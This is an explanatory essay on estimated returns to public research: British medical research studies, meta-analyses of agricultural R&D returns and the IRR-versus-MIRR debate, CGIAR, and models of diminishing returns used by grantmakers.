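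A share of citations also does not show what would have happened without British research. The cancer study accepts that some or all of the treatments might have reached British patients anyway, though probably later. In that case, British research brought the treatments forward by a few years, which could be worth more or less than 17% of the total. On the other hand, the studies leave out all the gains from British research to patients in other countries.

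A few successes supplied most of the benefit. The cancer team valued seven areas and got a total of £124 billion.

| Area | Share of net benefit |
|---|---|
| Less smoking | 65% |
| Cervical screening | 24% |
| Breast cancer treatment | 10% |
| Bowel screening, breast screening, and treatment of prostate and colorectal cancer | 1% |

Excluding the benefits of the fall in smoking lowers the estimated return on cancer research from 10.1% to 2.4%. The researchers call this case unrealistic, since it is unlikely that so many smokers would have quit, or that governments would have passed such strict laws, if nobody had known that smoking causes cancer. They also counted only avoided lung cancer deaths and left out heart disease. But taxes and advertising bans caused part of the fall in smoking, and the study leaves out any costs of these measures outside the NHS.

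The estimated return on cancer research also leaves out the enjoyment that smokers gave up by quitting. Murphy and Topel argue that when people quit because they have learned of a danger, the net gain is about half the value of the better health. Halving the benefit from reduced smoking would lower the return on cancer research to roughly 7%. Half is probably too large a deduction for smokers who were addicted and wanted to quit anyway.

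### The economic return added on top

The best-known figure from these studies is much higher than 7 or 10%. King's College London's *Medical research* tells the public that every £1 invested returns about 25p every year, for ever. Around two-thirds of that is an estimated gain in GDP rather than in health, and it arises mainly because public medical research prompts companies to do more research of their own.

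The British teams did not measure the GDP return themselves. In 2008, they took 30% as the best estimate from a small literature, mostly American and only partly about medicine, in which returns ranged from 20 to 67%. Adding the 9% health return for cardiovascular research gave a total of 39%. A later British study by Sussex and colleagues found that each extra £1 of public research spending was associated with another £0.83 to £1.07 of private research spending. *The impact generated by publicly and charity-funded research in the United Kingdom* gives the resulting GDP return as 15 to 18%. The musculoskeletal team used 17%, which lowered the combined return to between 24 and 27%, even though the health evidence had not become less favourable.

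Adding the two percentages is also a mistake, because internal rates of return (IRRs) are not additive when the benefits arrive at different times. Suppose £1 of research produces £3 worth of health in year 16 and 17p of extra income every year from year 1. The IRR is 7.1% for the health benefit alone and 17% for the income alone. For both together it is about 20%, not 24%, because at a discount rate of 20%, health that arrives in 16 years is worth very little today.

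### Named clinical trials

Economists can link a clinical trial to its benefits more directly than they can a whole field of research, because a trial has a known budget and a date on which doctors learned its result. Johnston and colleagues (2006) studied 28 large neurology trials, including several on stroke, in *Effect of a US National Institutes of Health programme of clinical trials on public health and costs*. The trials cost $335 million. The team estimated that over ten years the results gave Americans about 470,000 extra QALYs at a total cost of $3.6 billion, most of it for care. Valuing each QALY at GDP per person, roughly $40,000, they estimated a net benefit of $15.2 billion.

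Only six of the 28 trials led to a measurable improvement in health. The calculation includes the cost of the other 22, which a case study of a single success would leave out. In total, the programme spent about $56 million on trials per trial that improved health.

*Economic Return From the Women's Health Initiative Estrogen Plus Progestin Clinical Trial* (Roth et al., 2014) values a single trial. The trial cost about $260 million and found in 2002 that a common hormone treatment for women after menopause did more harm than good. Millions of women stopped taking it or never started. The paper models the following decade with and without the trial, and estimates that the trial prevented 126,000 cases of breast cancer and 76,000 of cardiovascular disease but led to 263,000 more fractures. At $100,000 per QALY, it estimates a net return of $37.1 billion, or about $140 per dollar spent on the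 trial.

This is good evidence that a trial can be extremely valuable by showing that a popular treatment is harmful. But we can infer little from it about the average trial, because few treatments have so many users and so much hidden harm. The return also depends on how long doctors would have kept prescribing the hormones without the trial. A large British study linked the hormones to breast cancer only a year later, so some of the women would probably have stopped taking them anyway.

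The lowest cost per year of life comes from Unger and colleagues (2023), in *Population, Clinical, and Scientific Impact of National Cancer Institute's National Clinical Trials Network Treatment Studies*. They estimated that publicly funded American cancer trials since 1980 had added 14.2 million years of life by 2020, at a federal cost of $326 per year of life. This covers the research but not the treatment of patients. In the neurology programme, the trials alone cost about $700 per QALY, or nearly $7,700 with care included. A figure as low as $326 shows that trials are a small part of the cost of saving lives with new treatments, but it can't be used to judge whether the treatments are worth buying.

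All three studies also leave out the cost of earlier research. A new drug can go to trial only after other scientists have discovered it and tested its safety, so the estimated return is for spending on the last step alone.

### What a QALY is worth

The British studies value a QALY at £25,000, the middle of the range used by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) to decide what treatments the NHS in England should pay for. For many years, NICE normally accepted treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025, the government announced that the range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of an agreement with the United States on medicine prices.

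The threshold is meant to reflect what other patients lose when the NHS pays for a new drug, since its budget is limited and it then has less money for everything else. *Methods for the estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence cost-effectiveness threshold* (Claxton et al., 2015) estimated that loss by comparing spending and death rates across local areas of England. It found that other patients lose one QALY for about every £13,000 diverted from their care, with an 89% chance that the true figure is below £20,000. The study had data on deaths but had to assume how quality of life changed along with them, so the exact figure is uncertain. If it is about right, other patients lose more than two QALYs for each one provided by a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY.

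British officials use a third value, £60,000, to assess government policies in general. It is an estimate of what society thinks a QALY is worth, not of what the NHS can buy with the money. The musculoskeletal study reports the return on research at all of these values.

| Value of a QALY | Basis | Net benefit | British share (30%) | IRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £13,000 | Claxton's estimate | £5.6 billion | £1.7 billion | 0.8% |
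| £20,000 | Bottom of NICE's older range | £11.7 billion | £3.5 billion | 5.0% |
| £25,000 | Middle of the older range | £16.0 billion | £4.8 billion | 6.8% |
| £30,000 | Middle of the new range | £20.4 billion | £6.1 billion | 8.1% |
| £60,000 | Value to society | £46.5 billion | £14.0 billion | 12.9% |

Valuing a QALY at £13,000 instead of £25,000, or about half as much, cuts the net benefit by almost two-thirds because the cost of care does not change. The return falls from 6.8% to 0.8%, below even the 1.5% rate at which HM Treasury discounted health in early 2026.

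The lower value is probably the right one for a government choosing between research and care. At £13,000 per QALY, the £1.4 billion spent on research could have bought about 108,000 QALYs of ordinary care immediately. The extra care required by the new treatments took about 444,000 QALYs from other patients, leaving a net gain of 428,000. British research accounts for 128,000 of that, about a fifth more than the same money would have produced if spent on care, but with a delay of 16 years. A donor whose money would not otherwise have gone to the NHS has a better case for valuing the health gained at £60,000 per QALY, but should still count the cost of care as QALYs lost by other patients.

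NICE's new range does not make past research more valuable. If the NHS agrees to pay more per QALY, drug companies can charge more, and a larger share of the benefit from future research will go to them rather than to patients.

The value assigned to a QALY matters less for cancer research. At £13,000 per QALY, its return would still be roughly 4%, because the largest source of benefit was people smoking less, which saved the NHS money.

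## Reviews of published estimates, and why many are too high

The typical published estimate of the return to farm research is about 40% a year, compared with the 7 to 10% that British researchers found for the health gains from medical research. Either governments have neglected one of their best investments for decades, or many of the estimates are too high. A small group of economists centred on the University of Minnesota has collected more than 2,600 of these estimates to find out which.

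### Half a century of farm estimates

A meta-analysis is a statistical study of the results of other studies. Alston, Chan-Kang and colleagues (2000), in *A Meta-Analysis of Rates of Return to Agricultural R&D*, searched for every estimate of the return to farm research published since 1953. They found 1,886 estimates in 292 studies, with an average return of 81% a year.

A few extreme results can dominate an average like this. The team had already excluded two estimates, of 724,323% and 455,290% a year, which would have raised the average by more than 600 percentage points. The remaining estimates for research alone ranged from −7.4% to 5,645%. The median of all the estimates was 44.3%, which is a better guide to the typical study. Only 21% of the estimates fell between 40 and 60%, the range economists often quoted as normal.

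The team used a regression to relate 1,128 of the estimates to features of the research and of the study. Returns were lower for broad programmes and for products with long production cycles. Regression studies that allowed only a short time for research to have an effect tended to report high returns. But so much of the variation was noise that Alston and colleagues thought the averages in earlier reviews "reveal little meaningful information".

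Three later reviews added more studies: *Recalibrating the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural R&D* (Rao, Hurley and Pardey, 2012), *Returns to Food and Agricultural R&D Investments Worldwide, 1958-2011* (Hurley, Pardey and Rao, 2014) and *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D* (2020).

| Year of review | Studies collected | Mean IRR | Median IRR |
|---|---|---|---|
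| 2000 | 292 | 81% | 44.3% |
| 2012 | 359 | 74.3% | 43% |
| 2014 | 372 | 67.6% | 42.6% |
| 2020 | 492 | 59.2% | 39.0% |

The percentages in the last row cover the 2,126 estimates that the economists could convert to other measures. The median of all 2,627 internal rates of return (IRRs) in that collection was 37.5%.

The fall in published returns is weak evidence that true returns to research have fallen, because methods changed so much over the same period. Rao, Hurley and Pardey (2016), in *Are Agricultural R&D Returns Declining and Development Dependent?*, report a median of 49.5% in studies published from 1959 to 1972 and 25.4% in those published from 2006 to 2015. They found no statistically significant trend after allowing for changes in what economists studied and how. They call this convincing evidence that returns have been stable, which is too strong, because a regression can miss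 a real decline and a simpler version of theirs gave different estimates for the effect of the dates.

### What 74% a year would mean

In 2000, the US Department of Agriculture and the state agricultural experiment stations spent $4.1 billion on research. Rao and colleagues calculated that if this money grew at the average published return of 74.3% a year, it would be worth $4.7 sextillion (47 followed by 20 zeros) in 2050. At the median return of 43%, it would be worth $240 quadrillion, more than 1,600 times the forecast world output for that year.

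The benefit-cost ratios (BCRs) in the same collection look far more reasonable. Their median was 11. At that ratio, the $4.1 billion would produce benefits worth about $45 billion.

To see how two measures of the same kind of research can differ so much, suppose a project costs $1 million and pays $500,000 a year for 30 years. Its IRR is almost exactly 50%. The total value of the payments after 30 years depends on what the recipients do with them.

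| Use of each payment | Value after 30 years |
|---|---|
| Spent immediately | $15 million |
| Invested at 10% | $82 million |
| Invested at 50% | $192 billion |

The IRR is the same in every row, but only the last row matches the usual meaning of "50% a year", which is that $1 million grows by half every year for 30 years. For that to happen, the recipients would have to reinvest their gains at the same 50% return. Farmers and shoppers who gain from a better wheat variety have no such investments, and they spend most of the gain anyway.

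The IRR also discounts a project's later costs at the same high rate. The average evaluation covers almost 23 years of costs. At a rate of 40%, a dollar spent in the tenth year counts as 3.5 cents.

Griliches saw the problem in 1958. He included an IRR for hybrid corn at another economist's suggestion, but he did not think the method was sensible, because it valued a dollar spent on research in 1910 at $2,300 in 1933. He preferred to value past spending using a reasonable rate of return on some other social investment. At 10% a year, the 1910 dollar would have been worth about $9 in 1933.

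Economists used the IRR anyway. In the 2012 collection, 95% of the studies reported an IRR and only 26% reported a BCR. Rao and colleagues suspect that governments do not believe the results. They repeat an old story about a US Secretary of Agriculture, "Tama Jim" Wilson, who asked his staff how much the country profited from his department's research. The staff estimated nearly $1,000 a year for every dollar spent. Wilson told them to cut it to $500, because the public and Congress would not believe more.

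### The modified internal rate of return

The modified internal rate of return (MIRR) replaces the project's own rate with an ordinary one. Let C be the present value of the costs and B the present value of the benefits, both at an ordinary rate r, and let T be the number of years from the first spending to the last benefit. If the recipients invest every benefit at r, they will have B × (1 + r)^T in year T. The MIRR, m, is the yearly rate at which C would grow to the same amount:

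C × (1 + m)^T = B × (1 + r)^T

Dividing both sides by C turns B/C into the benefit-cost ratio, and taking the T-th root gives

MIRR = (1 + r) × BCR^(1/T) − 1

In the 2020 review, the median benefit-cost ratio was 5.4 at a 10% discount rate. Assuming a 30-year period, this is equivalent to a modified internal rate of return of 16.4% (1.10 × 5.4^(1/30) ≈ 1.164), less than half the median internal rate of return of 37.5%.

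The MIRR depends on the rate that the economist chooses, as the medians from the same review show.

| Assumed rate | Median BCR | Median MIRR | MIRR minus assumed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.2 | 12.6% | 7.6 points |
| 10% | 5.4 | 16.4% | 6.4 points |
| 15% | 3.9 | 20.3% | 5.3 points |
| 20% | 3.1 | 24.6% | 4.6 points |

As the assumed rate rises, the BCR falls but the MIRR rises, because the recipients earn more on the benefits, not because the research has improved. A MIRR therefore means little unless the economist also states the assumed rate. In the study of 48 American states, for example, the average IRR of 22.7% becomes a MIRR of 9.9% at an assumed rate of 3%, and the reader needs to know that rate before comparing the 9.9% with the 16.4% above.

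The MIRR also depends on the number of years. With a BCR of 5.4 and a 10% rate, it is 19.7% over 20 years and 13.8% over 50.

Few studies publish their costs and benefits year by year, so the economists had to reconstruct them. They assumed that costs and benefits each rise, stay level and then fall, and searched for the shapes that best fitted the IRR and BCR a study reported. This was possible for 412 of the 2,126 evaluations. For the other 1,714, they predicted the BCR with a regression on the IRR and the length of the delays. About four-fifths of the BCRs used to calculate the median of 5.4 are therefore predictions, although several regression methods gave similar medians.

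The choice of measure also changes which research looks best. When the economists ranked the 412 evaluations by IRR and then by BCR at a common 10% rate, many projects moved by more than 100 places. Among crops, rice research has the highest median IRR (60.6%) but maize research has the highest median BCR (8.3), so a funder who used IRRs to choose between crops might easily have picked the wrong one.

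### The argument over the IRR

Hurley, Rao and Pardey (2014), in *Re-examining the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural Research*, used the MIRR to recalculate published returns and lowered the median from 39% to 9.8%. In a comment on the paper, Oehmke (2017) rejected their main criticism of the IRR. He argued that the IRR makes no inherent assumption about reinvestment, because the economist already includes any decision to reinvest when specifying the project. Hurley, Rao and Pardey (2017) replied that some properties he attributed to the MIRR are not inherent to it. They disagreed with him about whether others were desirable, and kept their recommendation.

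Oehmke is right about the algebra, because the project that pays $500,000 a year has an IRR of 50% whether its recipients invest the money or spend it. The $4.7 sextillion figure is therefore a good reason not to read an IRR as a rate of compound interest, but it does not show that anyone overestimated the benefits of research.

However, people do read the IRR as compound interest. The 2020 review describes presentations in which distinguished economists and government officials compared a project's IRR with the yearly return on their retirement accounts. This is a good practical reason to report a different measure, probably the BCR, since the MIRR adds only an assumption about T to it.

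Changing the measure does not correct any mistakes in the original studies. If a project's costs come before its benefits and its IRR is above the discount rate, its BCR is above 1 and its MIRR is also above the discount rate. The drop from 37.5% to 16.4% is therefore no reason to think that farm research was a worse investment than previously thought. To show that, an economist would have to find errors in the benefits, costs or dates.

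### Errors that make returns too high

Economists tend to study research that worked. One way to estimate how much this raises reported returns is to compare studies of particular crops with studies of all farm research in a state or country, since a total budget includes the failures. In the 2020 review, the median BCR at a 10% discount rate was 6.4 for crop research and 4.2 for agriculture as a whole, about a third lower. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the studies. But the 2000 review also found lower returns for broader programmes after adjusting for many such differences, so the tendency to study successful research probably explains part of the gap.

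Selective publication is a separate problem, because even an economist who picks projects at random may not publish a disappointing result. The 2000 review suggests that the main reason for evaluating farm research may be to gather support for its funding. If so, the agencies involved have little reason to publicise a low return. Only about a third of the publications in that review were in refereed journals, so journal editors' preferences cannot fully explain selective publication.

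Economists often test for selective publication by checking whether imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones. This doesn't work for most case studies, which give a return without a margin of error, but the published figures can still be used to estimate how large the problem might be. If the least favourable third of all evaluations were never published, the true median would be the value that a quarter of the published evaluations fall below. At a 10% discount rate, that is a BCR of 2.9, compared with the published median of 5.4. The one-third share is a guess and is probably too high.

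Crediting one agency with the results of other people's research can cause a larger error. If private companies or foreign laboratories produced half of the benefit, the true BCR is half of the published one. Half is the highest share that the 48-state study allows for. The error could be even larger for joint projects between international and national research centres.

Many studies also assume that the benefits of research arrive sooner than they do, which mostly inflates the IRR. In a quarter of the evaluations in the 2020 review, the first benefits came within a year of the first spending, which is far too soon for a new crop variety. A quarter of the evaluations covered no more than 20 years in total. Rao and colleagues found in 2016 that a longer wait for the first benefits was associated with lower returns in developing countries, but not in developed ones.

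Some of the published returns include inflation. About 18% of the estimates in the 2012 review were nominal, and their median was 50%, compared with 42% for those adjusted for inflation. The eight-point difference is a plausible inflation rate for some countries and decades, though the two groups of studies may differ in other ways.

Finally, most studies ignore the cost of raising taxes. Taxes discourage some work and investment, so a dollar of public money costs the economy more than a dollar. Rao and colleagues cite estimates of the extra cost that range from zero to 56 cents. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top lowers their average MIRR only from 12.8% to 11.2%, but raising the cost of every dollar to $1.56 cuts the BCR by 36%. The MIRR falls less because it spreads the loss over several decades. Even halving a BCR of 5.4 lowers the MIRR only from 16.4% to 13.7%.

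### Gains that the estimates miss

Other omissions make returns look too low. A national study usually leaves out the gains to foreign farmers who adopt the same crop varieties. For American public research outside defence, Fieldhouse and his colleagues roughly estimated that the worldwide return is twice the domestic one. If farm research is similar, counting foreign gains would cancel the effect of giving half the credit to other researchers. A national government might reasonably ignore those gains, but a charity that cares about everyone equally should count them.

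The economic-surplus method also puts no value on better health. When food becomes cheaper, it counts the money a family saves but not the benefit to a child who avoids malnutrition. It gives a dollar saved by a poor family the same weight as a dollar saved by a rich one. Pardey (2022), in *Agri-food R&D*, notes that poor people spend 60 or 70% of their income on food and rich people 10 to 15%, so the poor gain more from lower prices relative to their income. In principle, an economist could give their gains more weight, which would raise the estimated return on research into staple crops.

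Research on forests and natural resources has a median IRR of about 38%, somewhat below the median for all farm research. Hurley and colleagues suggest in their 2014 review that economists may be missing benefits with no market price, such as cleaner water, though they allow that the returns may really be lower. Surplus calculations can also miss harms with no market price, so they will overstate the value of a fertiliser that raises yields but pollutes rivers.

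Returns to basic research are the hardest to estimate. The 2014 review found only 16 estimates, with a median of 29.8%, the lowest of any type of research. The benefits of basic research are spread so widely that economists have trouble tracing them to their source. Hurley and colleagues think this explains the low median better than poor results do, but 16 estimates are too few to settle the matter.

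### Ten dollars for every dollar

CGIAR is an international network of farm research centres, founded in 1971, that works mainly on staple crops for poor countries. Its early centres helped create the high-yielding wheat and rice of the Green Revolution. *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) estimates that the network has spent about $60 billion in present value and returned ten times as much.

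The three economists collected more than 400 studies of public farm research in low- and middle-income countries, 78 of them on CGIAR's work. They converted the reported returns into BCRs, using the same method for each study. *Rekindling the Slow Magic of Agricultural R&D* (2021), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, reports a median of about 10 for both CGIAR and national research agencies. They also got about 10 when they used a regression to adjust for differences between the studies.

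Estimates vary widely around that figure. Pardey says many of the CGIAR studies found ratios of 2 to 7, while a number found more than 47. Ten dollars per dollar is therefore a poor forecast for any single project.

Alston, Pardey and Rao (2021), in *Payoffs to a half century of CGIAR research*, report two checks on the result. One estimates how much of the growth in farm productivity came from CGIAR. The other adds up the benefits found by nine large studies, which total about $1.8 trillion. They credited about a quarter of this, $450 billion, to CGIAR alone and most of the rest to its national partners.

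Dividing $450 billion by CGIAR's total spending gives a ratio of about 7. This is probably the most convincing figure in the review, because the cost includes every project CGIAR ever funded, while the benefit comes from only nine groups of successes. The ratio would hold even if everything else had failed. The weak point is CGIAR's quarter share, which depends on what national agencies would have achieved without it. If they would have bred similar varieties a few years later, CGIAR's true share is smaller.

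The review's sponsor had an interest in the result. According to the foreword to *The Magic of CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020), a summary of the review, the work was commissioned by the Supporters of Agricultural Research Foundation, which the foreword describes as an advocacy organisation. However, Pardey and Rao had spent years arguing that published returns to farm research look far too high, which an advocate would not normally do.

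### How much survives correction

No review has corrected every error at once, but the table gives a rough estimate of how much the corrections could matter. It starts with the median BCRs from the 2020 review and makes three deductions in turn. The tax cost of 25 cents per dollar is the main assumption of the 2012 review. The deduction for other research is half, the highest share of credit that the 48-state team conceded to it, and the ten-year delay is invented.

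| Correction | BCR at 5% | BCR at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| Taxes cost an extra 25 cents per dollar | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Half of the benefit goes to other research | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Benefits arrive ten years later | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The last step lowers the ratios too much if earlier research budgets were smaller. If budgets had grown 3.8% a year, as American farm research spending did, the final ratios would be 2.9 and 1.2. If the least favourable third of evaluations had also gone unpublished, the ratios would fall to about 1.3 and 0.6.

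Farm research therefore very probably paid for itself at ordinary interest rates, even on unfavourable assumptions and without counting better health or foreign gains. The case is much less secure at a 10% discount rate. The claim that it returned 40% a year, in the sense of money that grows by 40% every year, is untenable.

Pardey draws a stronger conclusion from the CGIAR result, that public spending on farm research should at least double. He argues that a government should keep adding money until the last dollar produces only a dollar of benefits, so in his view a ratio of 10 shows gross underinvestment. But his rule applies to the marginal return, and 10 is an average. If a few ratios above 47 account for much of the total, an extra dollar will earn $10 only if additional projects are just as likely to include a success of that size. The lack of a clear decline in returns over the decades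 is mildly encouraging but inconclusive, because scientific knowledge was growing along with the budgets. A government that doubled its spending next year would not have decades of new science to draw on.

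## Models of how returns fall as funding grows

With a model of how returns fall, we can calculate how far an average return, such as CGIAR's ten dollars per dollar, is above the marginal return. Suppose that the total benefit from a research field is

benefit = k × ln(spending)

where k is a constant and spending is everything the field has spent so far. Spending has grown from $1 million to $100 million. The added $99 million produced k × ln(100), or 4.61k, which is 0.0465k per million. The next million will produce about k/100, or 0.01k. The average return on the added money is therefore about 4.7 times the return on the next dollar.

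If the average benefit-cost ratio was 10, the next dollar would earn about $2.15, and a second $100 million would earn about $1.50 per dollar. If it was 5, the cautious estimate from Jones and Summers, the next dollar would barely break even.

These results depend on the logarithm, so we need a reason to expect that pattern.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on research whose chance of success is unknown. He starts with a single problem of fixed difficulty D, which is solved once spending reaches D, while spending less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D even to within a factor of ten, which he takes to mean, roughly, that no tenfold range of difficulty has more than a 30% chance of containing D.

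The simplest way to describe such ignorance is to assume that D lies somewhere between x and y and is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between them. Then

chance of success by the time spending reaches z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If x is $1 million and y is $10 billion, spending $10 million gives a 25% chance of success, $100 million gives 50% and $1 billion gives 75%. Every doubling adds 7.5 percentage points. The chance added by one more dollar is 1 / (z × ln(y/x)), where z is total spending, so it halves whenever z doubles.

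Those odds apply before work begins. If the field has already spent z without success, the easier possibilities are ruled out and the chance per extra dollar becomes 1 / (z × ln(y/z)). After $100 million without success, the next million has a 0.22% chance of solving the problem, compared with 0.11% under the original formula. The estimate rises after failure because the model assumes that $10 billion would be enough. If there was instead a 50% chance from the start that the problem had no solution, then after $100 million without success the chance that it can be solved falls to a third, and the next million has only a 0.07% chance of solving it.

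### A field of many problems

A research field usually contains many problems, and in Cotton-Barratt's second derivation their difficulties span several orders of magnitude. For example, a field might have ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, with hard problems no more valuable on average than easy ones. Researchers who begin with the easiest will spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten. Each group costs ten times as much as the one before and produces the same benefit, so returns are logarithmic. This pattern applies to what the field actually achieves, not just to the chance of success, as it does for a single problem.

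Researchers rarely know exactly how hard each problem is, so the analysis covers different orders in which they might tackle the problems. If they knew everything, they would start with the problems that have the highest ratio of benefit to cost. If they knew only the difficulties, they would start with the easiest problems. If they knew nothing, they might spend equally on all the problems at once.

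His example has 100 equally valuable problems. The first has a difficulty of 1, and each of the others is 1.05 times harder than the one before, so the hardest has a difficulty of 125. He gives the total difficulty as 2,484, but the sum of all 100 is

(1.05^100 − 1) / 0.05 = 2,610

He seems to have left out the hardest problem, but his other figures are correct. Because the benefits are equal, the problem with the best ratio is also the easiest, so starting with either is the same.

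| Total spent | Solved, easiest first | Solved, all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |
| 2,610 | 100 | 100 |

The next table shows how many times smaller the marginal return becomes as spending grows.

| Growth in spending | Exactly logarithmic | Easiest first | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 1,000 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

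Starting with the easiest problems gives almost exactly logarithmic returns. Returns fall more slowly if work proceeds on all the problems at once, because every solved problem leaves more money for the others. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens much in practice, since a growing field usually finds new questions faster than it runs out of old ones. With 200 problems instead of 100, the figure of 1.4 rises to 1.9.

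### When returns are not logarithmic

The pattern doesn't hold at the start of a field. In the example, doubling spending from 5 to 10 raises the number of problems solved from four to eight, so returns have hardly begun to diminish. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields but with its square root in new ones, so returns diminished more slowly in new fields. However, the number of good researchers is only a rough measure of progress.

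The logarithmic model also fails when few problems remain. It fails too if one discovery is worth more than all the others together, because the benefit then jumps when somebody makes that discovery and changes little before or after. If the easiest discoveries are also the most valuable, returns fall faster than a logarithm.

Some problems have a large predictable cost as well as an uncertain one. Raising total spending on a new vaccine from $1 million to $2 million will not protect a country if producing and delivering the doses costs billions. Early doublings of spending then achieve almost nothing, and nearly all of the benefit may come from a single later doubling.

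The evidence for logarithmic returns is mostly historical. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while research spending grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also grown roughly linearly despite exponential growth in spending, although Cotton-Barratt accepts that there may be other reasons. This is fairly weak evidence about the effect of additional funding. Anything that kept discoveries arriving at a steady rate, such as a limit on how many drugs regulators could review, would produce the same pattern, and extra money might then achieve nothing.

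The result also depends on whether "spending" means this year's budget or the total so far. Suppose a field has spent $1 billion so far and normally spends $50 million a year. If it spends $100 million this year instead, its year-end total is $1.10 billion rather than $1.05 billion. The marginal return is then less than 5% lower if the logarithm applies to total spending, but 50% lower if it applies to the yearly budget. Cotton-Barratt's derivations use total spending, which suits problems that stay solved. Using the yearly budget is more realistic when trained people are scarce, because money can't produce them quickly.

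The total also matters for the counterfactual, because an extra grant often only puts a field ahead of schedule. If a grant adds 1% to a field's total spending, the field is 1% ahead today but only 0.5% ahead once the total has doubled, which takes 23 years if the total grows by 3% a year.

### The isoelastic alternative

A more general model lets the marginal return fall at any constant proportional rate:

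marginal return = c / spending^η

Economists call this isoelastic. If spending rises by 1%, the marginal return falls by about η%. When η is 0, returns don't diminish, and when η is 1, this is the logarithmic model. The table is again for spending that has grown from $1 million to $100 million with an average BCR of 10.

| η | Fall in marginal return when spending doubles | Average divided by marginal return | BCR of the next dollar |
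|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.375 | 23% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 18 | 0.55 |

A field's average return doesn't show whether the field should expand or shrink. Two fields could have the same spending history and the same average return even though one should expand and the other should shrink.

The value of 0.375 comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its 2021 *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause* used the value for charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates programmes such as distributing bednets against malaria. For research and advocacy, the document assumed returns closer to logarithmic. This assumption is a starting guess, not an estimate from the results of past grants.

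Returns fall faster for research than for bednets because research needs scarce people. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro 2022) illustrates this with invented figures. A bednet charity's first $10 million might do 1,100 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and its second $10 million 1,000 times as much. For a malaria research charity, the multiple might fall from 2,000 to 500, because there may not be another dozen suitable specialists to hire.

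A funder's own returns can appear to fall more slowly when other donors support the same work. Berger and Oehlsen note in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell’s recommendations* that GiveWell expected about $421 million from other donors in 2024, enough to cover many of its best opportunities whatever Open Philanthropy did. Even with logarithmic returns, adding $100 million to $400 million from other donors lowers the marginal return by only 20%, whereas a sole funder that goes from $100 million to $200 million halves it.

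The choice of η greatly affects how much spending a funder can justify. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* announced that the minimum for its global health and wellbeing grants would fall from about 2,000 times the value of that cash gift to about 1,000. Halving the minimum justifies about 6.3 times as much spending if η is 0.375, but only twice as much if returns are logarithmic. The funder's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year rose 5.7-fold, from $175 million to $1 billion. This increase is not independent evidence for 0.375, because the funder already believed that GiveWell's returns fall slowly and had other reasons for the increase, including the hope of preparing charities for future donors.

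### How much tractability can vary

Grantmakers often compare problems by multiplying three factors, usually called importance (the value of solving the problem), tractability (the share of it that a given percentage increase in resources would solve) and neglectedness (the percentage increase that one more dollar represents). Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derives a similar formula from his model, which gives tractability a mathematical meaning.

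With logarithmic returns, tractability is the share of a problem that each doubling of resources solves, or the chance that a doubling solves the whole problem. Some people who compare causes argue that this share usually lies within a hundredfold range. They start from a typical value of 10% per doubling. One doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than that, and such opportunities are rare because somebody has normally taken them. A problem ten times less tractable than the typical one would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for a 10% chance of success, and most solvable problems are probably easier than that.

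If the argument is right, someone who agrees that one problem is 300 times more important than another would need a specific reason to dismiss the more important one as 100 times less tractable.

The lower end of the range is well supported, at least for problems that certainly have a solution. Under Cotton-Barratt's single-problem model, a 1% chance of success per doubling means that the possible difficulties cover 100 doublings, or about 30 orders of magnitude. No real research budget could vary by that much. A tractability below 1% therefore nearly always means that the problem may have no solution, that nobody has a plausible way to begin, or that the field's spending is still far below the minimum cost of success.

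But these exceptions are common among the problems that people argue about. A problem with a 1% chance of being solvable is 100 times less tractable than if it were certain to be solvable, and logarithmic returns don't rule that out. Other problems, such as clearing a known quantity of rubbish, don't have sharply diminishing returns, so progress per dollar is a better measure for them than progress per doubling. The argument is therefore useful against casual claims that a problem is intractable, but it can't be used to estimate how tractable a particular problem is. Calculations for AI alignment research depend on such an estimate, in the form of the share of a risk that each doubling of effort removes.

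### More researchers for the same growth

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns is from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who divide growth into two parts:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

The growth rate for computer chips comes from Moore's Law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell by about 7% a year for chips and about 5% a year for seed yields. Yields of corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton kept growing at about 1.5% a year, according to a summary by MIT Sloan, so the extra research maintained the old growth rate.

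The pattern extends beyond a few mature products. *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a report on an earlier version of the study, says that research productivity fell at more than 85% of the listed companies in the sample, by about 10% a year on average. EdCentral quotes the economists' conclusion that research effort across the American economy must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

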